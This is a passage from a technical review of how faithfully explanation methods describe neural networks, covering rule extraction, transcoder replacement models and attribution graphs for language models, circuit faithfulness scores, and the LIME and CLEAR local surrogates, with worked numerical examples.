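|---|---|---|
| 51 nodes | 4,423 | 7.62% |
| 39 nodes | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| 31 nodes | 408 | 9.56% |

Hada and colleagues chose the 39-node tree as their explanation. They trained it on the true labels, which they treat as equivalent to the network's answers because the network made almost no mistakes on the training images. The network's test error was 6.79%. Given that and the tree's test error, the tree's fidelity on the test images could be anywhere between 85.3% and 98.9%.

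A tree with only 39 nodes can still be hard to read. About 19 of these nodes are decisions, and together they use 1,366 features, an average of at least about 72 per decision. Each feature is an output of a convolutional layer that the tree doesn't explain.

### From proven local reasons to global rules

Global rules can also start from explanations of single decisions. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, August 2026) builds such rules this way for networks that classify items in a graph. One of its datasets, Cora, contains 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. The network assigns each paper to one of seven classes, using the words in that paper and in others up to two links away.

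One approach explains a simplified graph network, which has no nonlinear steps between its layers. The layers therefore collapse into a single weighted sum for each class, so joining them causes no error. The weighted sum also makes it easy to find a minimal sufficient reason for each prediction.

Suppose three words in a paper add 3, 2 and −1 to the lead of class A over class B. To test whether the first word is sufficient, we assume the worst about the other two:

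worst-case lead = contributions of the fixed words + negative contributions of the other words.

The lead is 3 − 1 = 2, so class A still wins and the first word alone is sufficient. With more than two classes, the test must hold against every other class. Dropping words one at a time, as long as the test still holds, leaves a minimal reason. This guarantees that the answer stays the same if any of the other words are removed, but not if new words are added, so the guarantee is narrower than that of an ordinary sufficient reason.

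To obtain global rules, Cavalcante and Rocha replace each paper's reason with statements such as "this word appears in the reason, in a paper one link away". They then train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these statements, and compare the results with those of LogicXGNN, an earlier method for extracting rules from graph networks.

| Dataset | Cavalcante and Rocha | LogicXGNN |
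|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100%; 6 rules | 100%; 4 rules |
| Cora | 90.7%; 77 rules | 78.6%; 318 rules |
| Citeseer | 83.5%; 72 rules | 76.6%; 445 rules |
| PubMed | 99.9%; 31 rules | 69.7%; 153 rules |

Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the guarantee does not carry over to the global rules. The influence of a word in a neighbouring paper depends on how the papers are linked, but the statements include only the word and its distance. Two papers can therefore have the same statements and different predictions. The decision tree adds further errors. On Cora, the rules disagree with the network on 9.3% of test papers, even though the reason for each individual prediction is proven.

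The comparison with LogicXGNN is also uneven. LogicXGNN was designed and tested mainly for classifying whole graphs, whereas these tasks involve single nodes. More importantly, the new rules can't be run without the network, because they require its answer before they can predict it. A reason contains only words that favour the predicted class over at least one rival, so the choice of words already reveals something about the answer. This may account for part of the 90.7%.

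The proven reasons can be long. On Cora, the median reason has 32 entries, each a word in a particular paper, and the longest has 2,426. On PubMed, the median is 292 and the longest has 45,288. The global rules on Cora are much shorter, with about eight conditions each.

### The size of network that rule extraction has reached

In these experiments, the networks that researchers have described with rules from input to output are small. The largest network in the ECLAIRE study, used for the breast-cancer tasks, has about 1,000 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 16 units, and roughly 130,000 weights. The deepest has five hidden layers. The simplified graph network for Cora has about 10,000 weights.

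Methods that explain only part of a network have scaled to larger networks. Hada and colleagues replaced the classifier layers of VGG16, and Geng and colleagues extracted rules from single layers of the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT. These rules take the network's internal activations as input, so they don't explain how the network computes those activations.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted 81 extraction methods, most suited to shallow networks. The 2026 review by Stan and colleagues covers 273 studies, 79 of them on extraction from trained networks. The number of such studies has levelled off since 2020, while work on systems that build symbols into the network or its training has grown.

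## Replacing the layers of a language model with interpretable parts

Even small language models are far larger than the networks that researchers have described with rules from input to output. To explain language models layer by layer, researchers instead train a more interpretable part to do what a layer does, then run the model with that part in its place. They call the result a replacement model.

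Each layer of a transformer usually has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block, made of hidden units called neurons, processes each token separately. Both blocks read from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token, and add their output to it. Most replacement models swap out the MLP blocks and keep the attention blocks.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

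Language models may use distributed representations because they have more concepts to represent than neurons, an idea called superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts by writing a layer's activity as

activity = x1 × d1 + x2 × d2 + … + error.

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each x is that feature's strength on the current input, which is zero for nearly all features. The last term is whatever the features don't capture, which *What is the functional role of SAE errors* calls the error term.

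Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty.

The penalty rises with the number and strength of active features, and λ sets its weight. Suppose each active feature adds 1 to the penalty. Using one more feature to reduce the squared error from 1.0 to 0.7 then lowers the loss only if λ is below 0.3. A higher λ therefore gives shorter descriptions that fit less well, as does a higher complexity weight β in the search for M-of-N rules.

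A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity but doesn't compute it, so the original layer still has to run. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) instead uses transcoders that learn to imitate a block's input-output behaviour. A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) explains that features from earlier layers can then help reconstruct later layers.

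| Part | Reads | Learns to produce | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | a layer's activity | the same activity | the activity, with an approximate copy |
| Transcoder | an MLP block's input | that block's output | one MLP block |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the input to every MLP block | the outputs of all the MLP blocks | all the MLP blocks together |

### A replacement model for every input

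Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on two models from the AI company Anthropic: an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l),

where a(k) lists the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and D(k→l) holds the weights with which they write to layer l. A feature is active only if its weighted input exceeds a threshold. The sparsity penalty passes each feature's strength, scaled by the size of its output weights, through a function that levels off at 1, so it roughly counts the active features.

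The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

To run the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction and let the attention blocks run as usual. Earlier approximations altered the inputs to each transcoder layer, so these inputs differed from the layer's training data. Errors could therefore compound, as they do in chains of layer rules.

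For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts, so as a global explanation it was wrong about the output on the other half. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy cases, such as the second half of a common phrase, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The match rate was far above chance for a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, and higher than that of a model with a separate transcoder for each layer.

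### Exact agreement on one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others; the numbers used to normalise the residual stream; and the replacement's error at each layer and token. They then fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values and add each error back as a constant. On that prompt, the local model's activations and output match the original's exactly.

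This agreement is exact because the error term is defined as whatever the transcoder misses. Suppose an MLP block outputs 5 on some prompt and the transcoder's features account for 3. The error term is then 2, which brings the total to 5. A transcoder with no features would have an error term of 5 and match just as well. Adding error terms therefore turns a global explanation of modest fidelity into a local one that matches the model exactly, but the match doesn't measure how good the features are.

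If the input changes so that the block's true output rises from 5 to 8 but the features' output rises only from 3 to 4, the local model gives 4 + 2 = 6 instead of 8. Ameisen and colleagues compare their model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

With everything else fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The weight of an edge is

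edge from s to t = strength of s × fixed weight from s to t,

and the incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the explanation doesn't cover where they come from.

The share of influence that comes from error nodes is therefore a more useful measure than the agreement. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with two scores. The completeness score gives partial credit for each node, according to how much of its input comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced from the input tokens to the output. For one prompt, about how to contact a patent examiner, the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

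Longer paths can explain why the replacement scores differ so much when completeness is nearly equal. If 80% of every node's input is accounted for, 64% of the influence is free of errors over a path of two steps, but only 41% over a path of four. Cross-layer features shorten the paths because one feature can write to many layers.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

One of the graphs shows how the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote that word's first letter in the correct position, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". Another graph shows Haiku adding 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path computes the last digit of the sum, 5, and another estimates the sum as around 92. Together they give 95.

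In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Haiku, including planning, refusals and hallucinations.

The default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the most interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether these diagrams are sufficient to produce the output, because the diagrams leave out necessary but unremarkable features, such as those that detect a maths problem. The completeness score applies to the graph, so the fidelity of the diagram, which is what most readers see, is unknown.

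Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request, even though the local replacement model reproduced the refusal exactly.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular token. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model drew on that token because it came after "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it chose 1945.

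The transcoder also contains weights between features that stay the same for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found these global connections hard to understand. Millions of features share one residual stream, and many large weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues did get a readable global picture for two-digit addition by keeping only the 2,931 features in the research model that are active on such problems.

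### Reconstruction error, loss recovered and top-token agreement

Some measures score a single replaced part and others score the whole model's output. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses two of the first kind:

error ratio = average size of the error / average size of the true output,

explained variance = 1 − average squared error / average squared distance of the true output from its mean.

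The error ratio and the explained variance can differ widely. Suppose a part's true output is 9 or 11 equally often, and its reconstruction is always off by 0.6. The error ratio is only 6%, because most of the output's size is a constant that any reconstruction could copy, but the explained variance is only 64%. Many papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which here is 36%.

A small reconstruction error can still damage the model if it falls on information that later layers need. Loss recovered therefore measures the effect on next-token prediction, where the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It is defined as

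loss recovered = (loss with layer removed − loss with layer replaced) / (loss with layer removed − original loss).

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the replacement is 3.2 and the loss with the layer removed is 10. The replacement then recovers 6.8 of the 7.0 increase in loss caused by removing the layer, or 97%. This percentage is high mainly because removing the layer does so much damage. The remaining increase of 0.2 still lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 18%. If each tenfold increase in training compute lowered the loss by 0.3, it would also be equivalent to training the original model with about a fifth of the compute.

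The percentage recovered also depends on the baseline. If the baseline sets the layer's output to its average instead of zero and the loss rises only to 4, the same replacement recovers 80%. The crosscoder scores from the study of compact proofs also depend on a baseline of this kind.

Top-token agreement is the easiest measure to understand and the closest to the fidelity of a rule set, but it doesn't show how far the probabilities have moved. KL divergence compares the two models' full sets of probabilities and is 0 when the two sets are identical. If the original model gives two tokens 51% and 49% and the replacement swaps them, the top token changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the original instead gives them 99% and 1% and the replacement gives them 55% and 45%, the top token stays the same, but the divergence is 0.54.

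### Circuit scores depend on how components are removed

Baselines are a bigger problem for circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling (ablating) everything outside it and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared ways of doing this.

Their main case is a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The correct answer is "Mary". The score compares the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, before and after ablation:

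faithfulness = (score for Mary − score for John, circuit only) / (score for Mary − score for John, full model).

If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 points and the circuit alone by 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. The original study reported 87%. It replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three different names, and accounted for the token positions where each head mattered.

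Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time. They used activity from a single other sentence instead of an average, ablated the connections between components instead of whole components, or ignored token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The circuit was defined by its connections, so ablating connections at specific positions matches the original hypothesis best. That method gave a median score well above 100%.

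Even the method of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. An average near 100% can hide scores that are too low on some prompts and too high on others. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

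No single score is correct, as a small transformer with an exactly known algorithm shows. It outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. The circuit must include this connection if ablation means setting it to zero, because that destroys the position information, but can omit it if ablation means substituting its value from another input of the same length, because that changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this network because researchers judged them by the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues judged them by the substitution circuit instead, all three found it perfectly.

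Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a task is undefined until researchers specify the ablation. This is less of a problem when the research question determines which ablation to use. Researchers can set components to zero if they want the circuit to include how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next, or use averages from sentences where a name also comes next if they want to study only the choice between names. Two circuits' scores are comparable only if the tests ablate components in the same way, and the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all did this differently.

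A circuit can also score highly because of the search that found it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) examines models trained to have few nonzero weights, which makes their circuits smaller and easier to read. Pruning these models for a task produced circuits with low loss even when the task was nonsense. The pruned circuit might not generalise like the full model, and its parts could play different roles than they did before pruning.

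### Agreement under interventions

The local replacement model by construction matches the original on the prompt it was built for, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing something inside both models and checking whether the results agree. They call this agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

In the addition example, reversing the activity of Haiku's features for a number ending in 6 made it answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the ones digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly showed which path each group of features belonged to, but it didn't always predict the exact answer.

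Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed during interventions, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is "nearly forced to be confirmed". Only effects further along a chain are a real test. Ameisen and colleagues also usually change several features at once, often by more than their original strength, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

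Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which connections matter. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

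Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but they matched the direction of these disturbances' effects slightly less accurately and made larger errors in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixing the normalisation is partly responsible for the errors in size.

### Matching outputs by different steps

A transcoder can reproduce every layer's output but compute it differently from the original model, and the sparsity penalty can favor this. Suppose layer 1 of a model computes "A and B", and layer 2 combines that with C to get "A and B and C". A faithful transcoder has one feature for each step, and both are active when all three conditions hold.

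A cross-layer transcoder could instead have two features in layer 1, one for "A and B and C" and one for "A and B but not C". The first would write the correct output directly to both layers, and the second would write only to layer 1. The transcoder would still reconstruct every output perfectly, but at most one feature would be active at a time, so the penalty would be lower. The resulting graph would show no connection from the first step to the second, although the original model relies on one.

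*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 study, demonstrates this failure in a toy model built from logical operations. The transcoders matched the model's behaviour but replaced its multi-step circuits with sums of single-step circuits. The study also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

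Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk themselves. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders showed a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model passes the information along in steps, the graph misrepresents how it works.

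Ordinary transcoders can also take shortcuts. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, with one neuron per input for positive values and another for negative values. If the inputs are 2, −1 and 3, three neurons are active. If this exact combination occurs very often in the training data, a transcoder could memorise it with one feature that outputs 2, 1 and 3. This would incur a smaller sparsity penalty, but the feature would be useless for any other combination.

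### Replacement models in 2026

The best-known figure for a full replacement model is still about 50% agreement when the transcoder completely replaces the MLP blocks. It dates from March 2025, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives it. The figure comes from the 18-layer research model, so it doesn't show how well such a replacement would work for Haiku, let alone for the much more capable models released since.

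Shared tools such as Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* and the training library described in *CLT-Forge* have helped work on open models grow. The table lists the main figures.

| Study | Network | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | same top token | about 50% of selected prompts |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | reconstruction error | 21.7% |
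| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* | language model with 0.6 billion parameters | same top token | 98.7% on the study's own prompts |
| *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* | chess transformer | explained variance | above 60% for every part |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma 3 4B, one layer | similarity of responses to small input changes | about 0.3 |

The 98.7% top-token agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) is not comparable with the 2025 figure, which is a little over half as large, because the studies tested different tokens. The 2026 study measured agreement at one position in each of its own prompts, with 50 prompts for each stage of the task, whereas Ameisen and colleagues left out every token that the model predicted with high confidence. Top-token agreement is informative only for replacement models that run without error terms,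 because any that retain them score 100% automatically.

The chess study addresses the missing attention circuits by replacing both attention and MLP blocks with sparse parts. Its error ratios were all below 0.3. These are scores for individual parts, so they don't show how well the model would play with all its layers replaced.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) is the most direct challenge to transcoders. It tests whether they explain more than the model's own neurons, using openly available transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama model families. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the others to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this alone gave an unexplained variance above 100%, so they trained a single linear map for each layer to correct the output. The corrected neurons reproduced the model's next-token probabilities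 better than the transcoders did, but still had substantially higher reconstruction error.

Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that some of what transcoders learn reduces reconstruction error without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear maps were trained partly on KL divergence, the measure used in the test, while the standard transcoder objective does not include it. But it shows that one explanation can have lower reconstruction error than another and still change the model's output more.

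They also found that, two-thirds of the way through the models, between 38% and 83% of the transcoders' feature activations came from features that closely copied a single neuron. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they compared how the transcoder and the original MLP block respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same pattern of responses, and nearly all of it came from the neuron-like features. The other features alone reached about 0.05.

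Most features also did not reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run. With a million features, only about 22,000 did, which is close to the 20,480 directions given by the layer's neurons. If the remaining features described real parts of the model, one would expect more of them to appear in both runs.

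Transcoders did better at isolating specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts as separate units, so a feature can be easy to name and help reconstruct a layer without corresponding to anything the model uses.

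## Explaining one decision with a local model: LIME and CLEAR

Researchers can build a local surrogate from a network's outputs alone, whereas a local replacement model, which explains a language model's output on one prompt, requires access to the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for building a local surrogate. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb singled out LIME as capable of very low fidelity.

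### How LIME works

LIME explains a network's output f(x) on an input x in four steps.

1. It describes x by yes-or-no components that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image. It then makes altered copies of x by removing some of these components at random.
2. It runs the network on each altered copy z and records the output f(z), usually the probability of one class.
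3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. It fits a linear formula g that uses at most K components, choosing the coefficients to minimise the sum of weight × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies. The coefficients are the explanation.

Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K components with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. It then refits the formula with only those components.

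The loan network approves anyone who has savings, or who has both an income and a clean record. Consider the applicant with an income and a clean record but no savings. There are only eight possible applicants, so we can use them all instead of sampling. If each fact that differs from this applicant's halves the weight, the best-fitting formula is

g = −0.15 + 0.44 × income + 0.44 × clean record + 0.56 × savings.

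If a score of at least 0.5 counts as an approval, the formula agrees with the network on seven of the eight applicants. The exception is the applicant with only savings, who differs from the original applicant in all three facts. The formula scores this applicant 0.41, but the network approves the loan.

The formula doesn't show where it stops being reliable, so it gives no grounds for predicting other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues later addressed this problem with a different kind of local explanation, called an anchor. An anchor is a rule with estimates of how often it holds and what share of cases it covers. For example, a rule might predict a low income for anyone under 28 who has never married, with 97% precision and 15% coverage. Anchors resemble the sufficient reasons that hold with probability δ.

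### The width of the neighbourhood

The coefficients also depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance. The table shows the formula for the same applicant with three different neighbourhoods.

| Each differing fact multiplies the weight by | Income | Clean record | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all applicants count equally) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1/10 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

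Savings are three times as important as income in the widest neighbourhood, but income is almost five times as important as savings in the narrowest. Each row is the best linear fit for its own weights, and nothing about the network determines which set of weights is right.

LIME's default neighbourhood for tables of numbers is very wide, covering the whole range of the data. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the software divides each feature's range into four bins and picks a bin at random for each feature. Because it draws each feature separately, the altered inputs can also combine values that never occur together, as TREPAN's can.

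The weights narrow this range only slightly. With the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, an altered input that falls in a different bin from x on every feature still has 51% of the maximum weight. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives a slightly smaller default, which would lower this to 41%.

Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones if the function is linear, and that LIME ignores features the function doesn't use, apart from sampling noise. But for models built from decision trees, the explanations can be misleading, and at some kernel widths a coefficient can become zero.

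A narrower neighbourhood isn't always better. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) explained a wine classifier and found that changing the neighbourhood's width could change the explanation drastically. At a very small width, all the coefficients were zero. This is probably because LIME's default regression penalises large coefficients, and the penalty dominates when nearly all the samples have weights close to zero.

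The best width also depends on how sharply the network's output curves near the input, which users generally don't know. *Green LIME* (2025) adds that this curvature can vary across the input space, so a width that suits one decision may not suit another.

### Different explanations from different runs

LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same decision can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) found otherwise in *S-LIME*. They explained one prediction of a breast cancer classifier 100 times, using 1,000 samples and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every explanation. In a separate set of 20 runs, 61% of pairs had the same most important feature.

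The results were worse for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 input values covering 24 hours of hospital records. For two patients, pairs of runs agreed on the most important value only 37% and 31% of the time. For the second patient, two lists of five values shared at most about 1.5 values on average.

Zhou and colleagues developed a version of LIME that keeps adding samples until a statistical test shows that the choice of features is unlikely to change. With up to 100,000 samples, each patient's most important value was the same in all runs.

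This removes most of the randomness but doesn't make the explanation faithful. An explanation with all its coefficients at zero would also be the same on every run. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear formula with a few features may be unsuitable for this kind of network.

### How CLEAR measures fidelity

White and Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, propose testing a local explanation by asking what would have changed the decision. Their method, CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression), follows the philosopher James Woodward's view that an explanation should show how the outcome would differ if conditions had been different.

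Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns $32,000, and the smallest change in salary that would reverse the decision is an increase of $3,000. White and Garcez call this change a b-perturbation, where "b" stands for boundary. CLEAR finds it by changing one feature in small steps, keeping the others fixed, until the model's classification changes.

CLEAR then fits a regression formula around the input and uses it to predict where the flip occurs. As *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) states the definition,

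counterfactual fidelity error = |estimated b-perturbation − actual b-perturbation|.

For a set of decisions and a tolerance T,

% fidelity = (number of b-perturbations with an error below T) / (number of feasible b-perturbations),

where a b-perturbation is feasible if the changed feature stays within its range in the training data.

In one example, a neural network estimates a 72% probability that a person has diabetes. The table shows the feature values at which this person's classification would flip. The values appear to be in standard deviations from the mean.

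| Feature | Current value | Actual flip | Predicted flip | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.24 | −1.08 | −0.72 | 0.37 |
| Body mass index | 0.65 | −0.89 | −0.73 | 0.17 |
| Age | 0.36 | −0.92 | −0.74 | 0.18 |

With the tolerance of 0.25 that White and Garcez use in their main experiments, the predictions for body mass index and age count as faithful but the one for glucose doesn't, so fidelity for this person is 67%. The formula predicts that the classification would change if glucose fell by 0.96, but the network's classification changes only when glucose falls by 1.32.

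CLEAR also differs from LIME in how it fits the formula. It generates 50,000 artificial inputs by default and keeps about 200, chosen to fill the space between x and the nearest points just past the decision boundary. The formula must match the network's output at x exactly, and it can include squares and products of features. Users can also add the actual flip points to the data used for fitting.

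### Results for CLEAR and LIME

White and Garcez tested both methods on five datasets. The classifiers were neural networks, except for a support vector machine on the iris dataset. They explained 100 test cases at a time and repeated each experiment 20 times. For LIME, they used 15,000 samples, tried several neighbourhood widths and turned off binning. The table shows % fidelity with a tolerance of 0.25.

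| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, fitted to the flip points too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris (flowers) | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit (loan default) | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast (cancer) | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column overstates how well CLEAR predicts, because the test measures its error at the same flip points used to fit the formula, and each flip point has ten times the weight of an ordinary sample. The middle column is a better guide, averaging 62% compared with 20% for LIME. But CLEAR's predictions on the credit data were outside the tolerance more than half the time.

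The experiments also show that more common measures of fit can miss these errors. On the credit data, LIME's formulas classified over 94% of test cases correctly and accounted for about 70% of the variation in the network's output, but their counterfactual fidelity was only 12%. In one experiment on the income data, CLEAR's formulas classified 98% of cases correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation, but their counterfactual fidelity was 59%.

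The score leaves out decisions that would flip only when two features change together, because CLEAR changes one feature at a time and so finds no b-perturbation for them. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) also points out that CLEAR and LIME assume each feature can change independently of the others. This is often untrue, as with a person's age and years of work experience.

### A formula that is exact at the input and wrong about the boundary

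A local formula can describe a network perfectly at one input and still misplace the boundary. Suppose a network has a single input x and outputs the probability

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(4−x)).

The probability reaches 0.5 at x = 4, so this is where the decision flips. At x = 2, the output is f(2) = 0.119 and the slope is f(2) × (1 − f(2)) = 0.105. The tangent line at that point is

g(x) = 0.119 + 0.105 × (x − 2).

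The tangent matches the value and slope of f exactly at x = 2, so no line describes the network better immediately around that point. But setting g(x) to 0.5 gives x = 5.63. The tangent therefore predicts that x must rise by 3.63 to flip the decision, when a rise of 2 is enough, so the counterfactual fidelity error is 1.63. In the other direction, the tangent gives negative probabilities for x below about 0.86.

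The line through the network's outputs at x = 2 and x = 4 has no counterfactual fidelity error, but its slope is 0.190, 81% steeper than the network's slope at x = 2. No straight line can match the slope at the input and also pass through the correct boundary. A formula with the same S-shape as f could do both, which is one reason CLEAR offers logistic regression.

### Is the comparison fair to LIME?

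LIME was built to approximate a network near an input, and the nearest boundary may be far away. In the example above, the tangent would do badly on CLEAR's test even though it does what a narrow local explanation should do. CLEAR also takes the boundary into account when selecting its data, and its test measures how well an explanation locates that boundary, so we would expect CLEAR to do better than LIME on it.

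White and Garcez anticipate this objection and reply that the test is appropriate if a satisfactory explanation must answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. That requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to know how to get a loan, but less convincing for someone who only wants to know which words in an email made a filter classify it as spam.

They also have evidence against LIME that doesn't depend on boundaries. In a LIME tutorial that explains a classifier of iris flowers, they compared the probabilities from LIME's formulas with the classifier's own. The two differed by more than 0.4 in about 20% of explanations, which makes those formulas poor local approximations. LIME's display did not include the formula's prediction, so users would not have noticed the difference. Ribeiro and colleagues had written that LIME could estimate its own faithfulness on the altered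 inputs and report it to users, but they left this for future work.

CLEAR's advantage doesn't come only from its more flexible formulas. Without squares and products, it was less faithful than before but still well ahead of LIME. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the choice of data and from making the formula match the network at x. (Garcez also co-wrote the survey that criticised LIME, so the survey and this experiment are not independent of each other.)

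Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness differently. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these features on average. However, the test didn't measure whether the coefficients were right, and none of the models was a neural network.

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL framework to measure local linear explanations for black-box models*, score an explanation's agreement with the network at the input, in the neighbourhood, and at the point where the explanation predicts a flip. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The tangent scores 1 at the input. At its predicted flip, x = 5.63, the tangent gives 0.50 and the network gives 0.84, so the score is 0.66.

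They applied these scores to LIME explanations of image classifiers. Dividing each image into more patches improved agreement at the input and in the neighbourhood, but reduced agreement at the predicted flip and between repeated runs. The improvement in the neighbourhood is partly an artefact of patch size, because hiding a small patch changes an image less than hiding a large one.

Newer versions of LIME replace the linear formula with a more flexible model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tested a nonlinear local model, which had a smaller error than LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses decision trees trained as neural networks and measures fidelity on the altered inputs generated around x. Such scores still depend on how the method chooses the neighbourhood.

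### The case for explaining one decision

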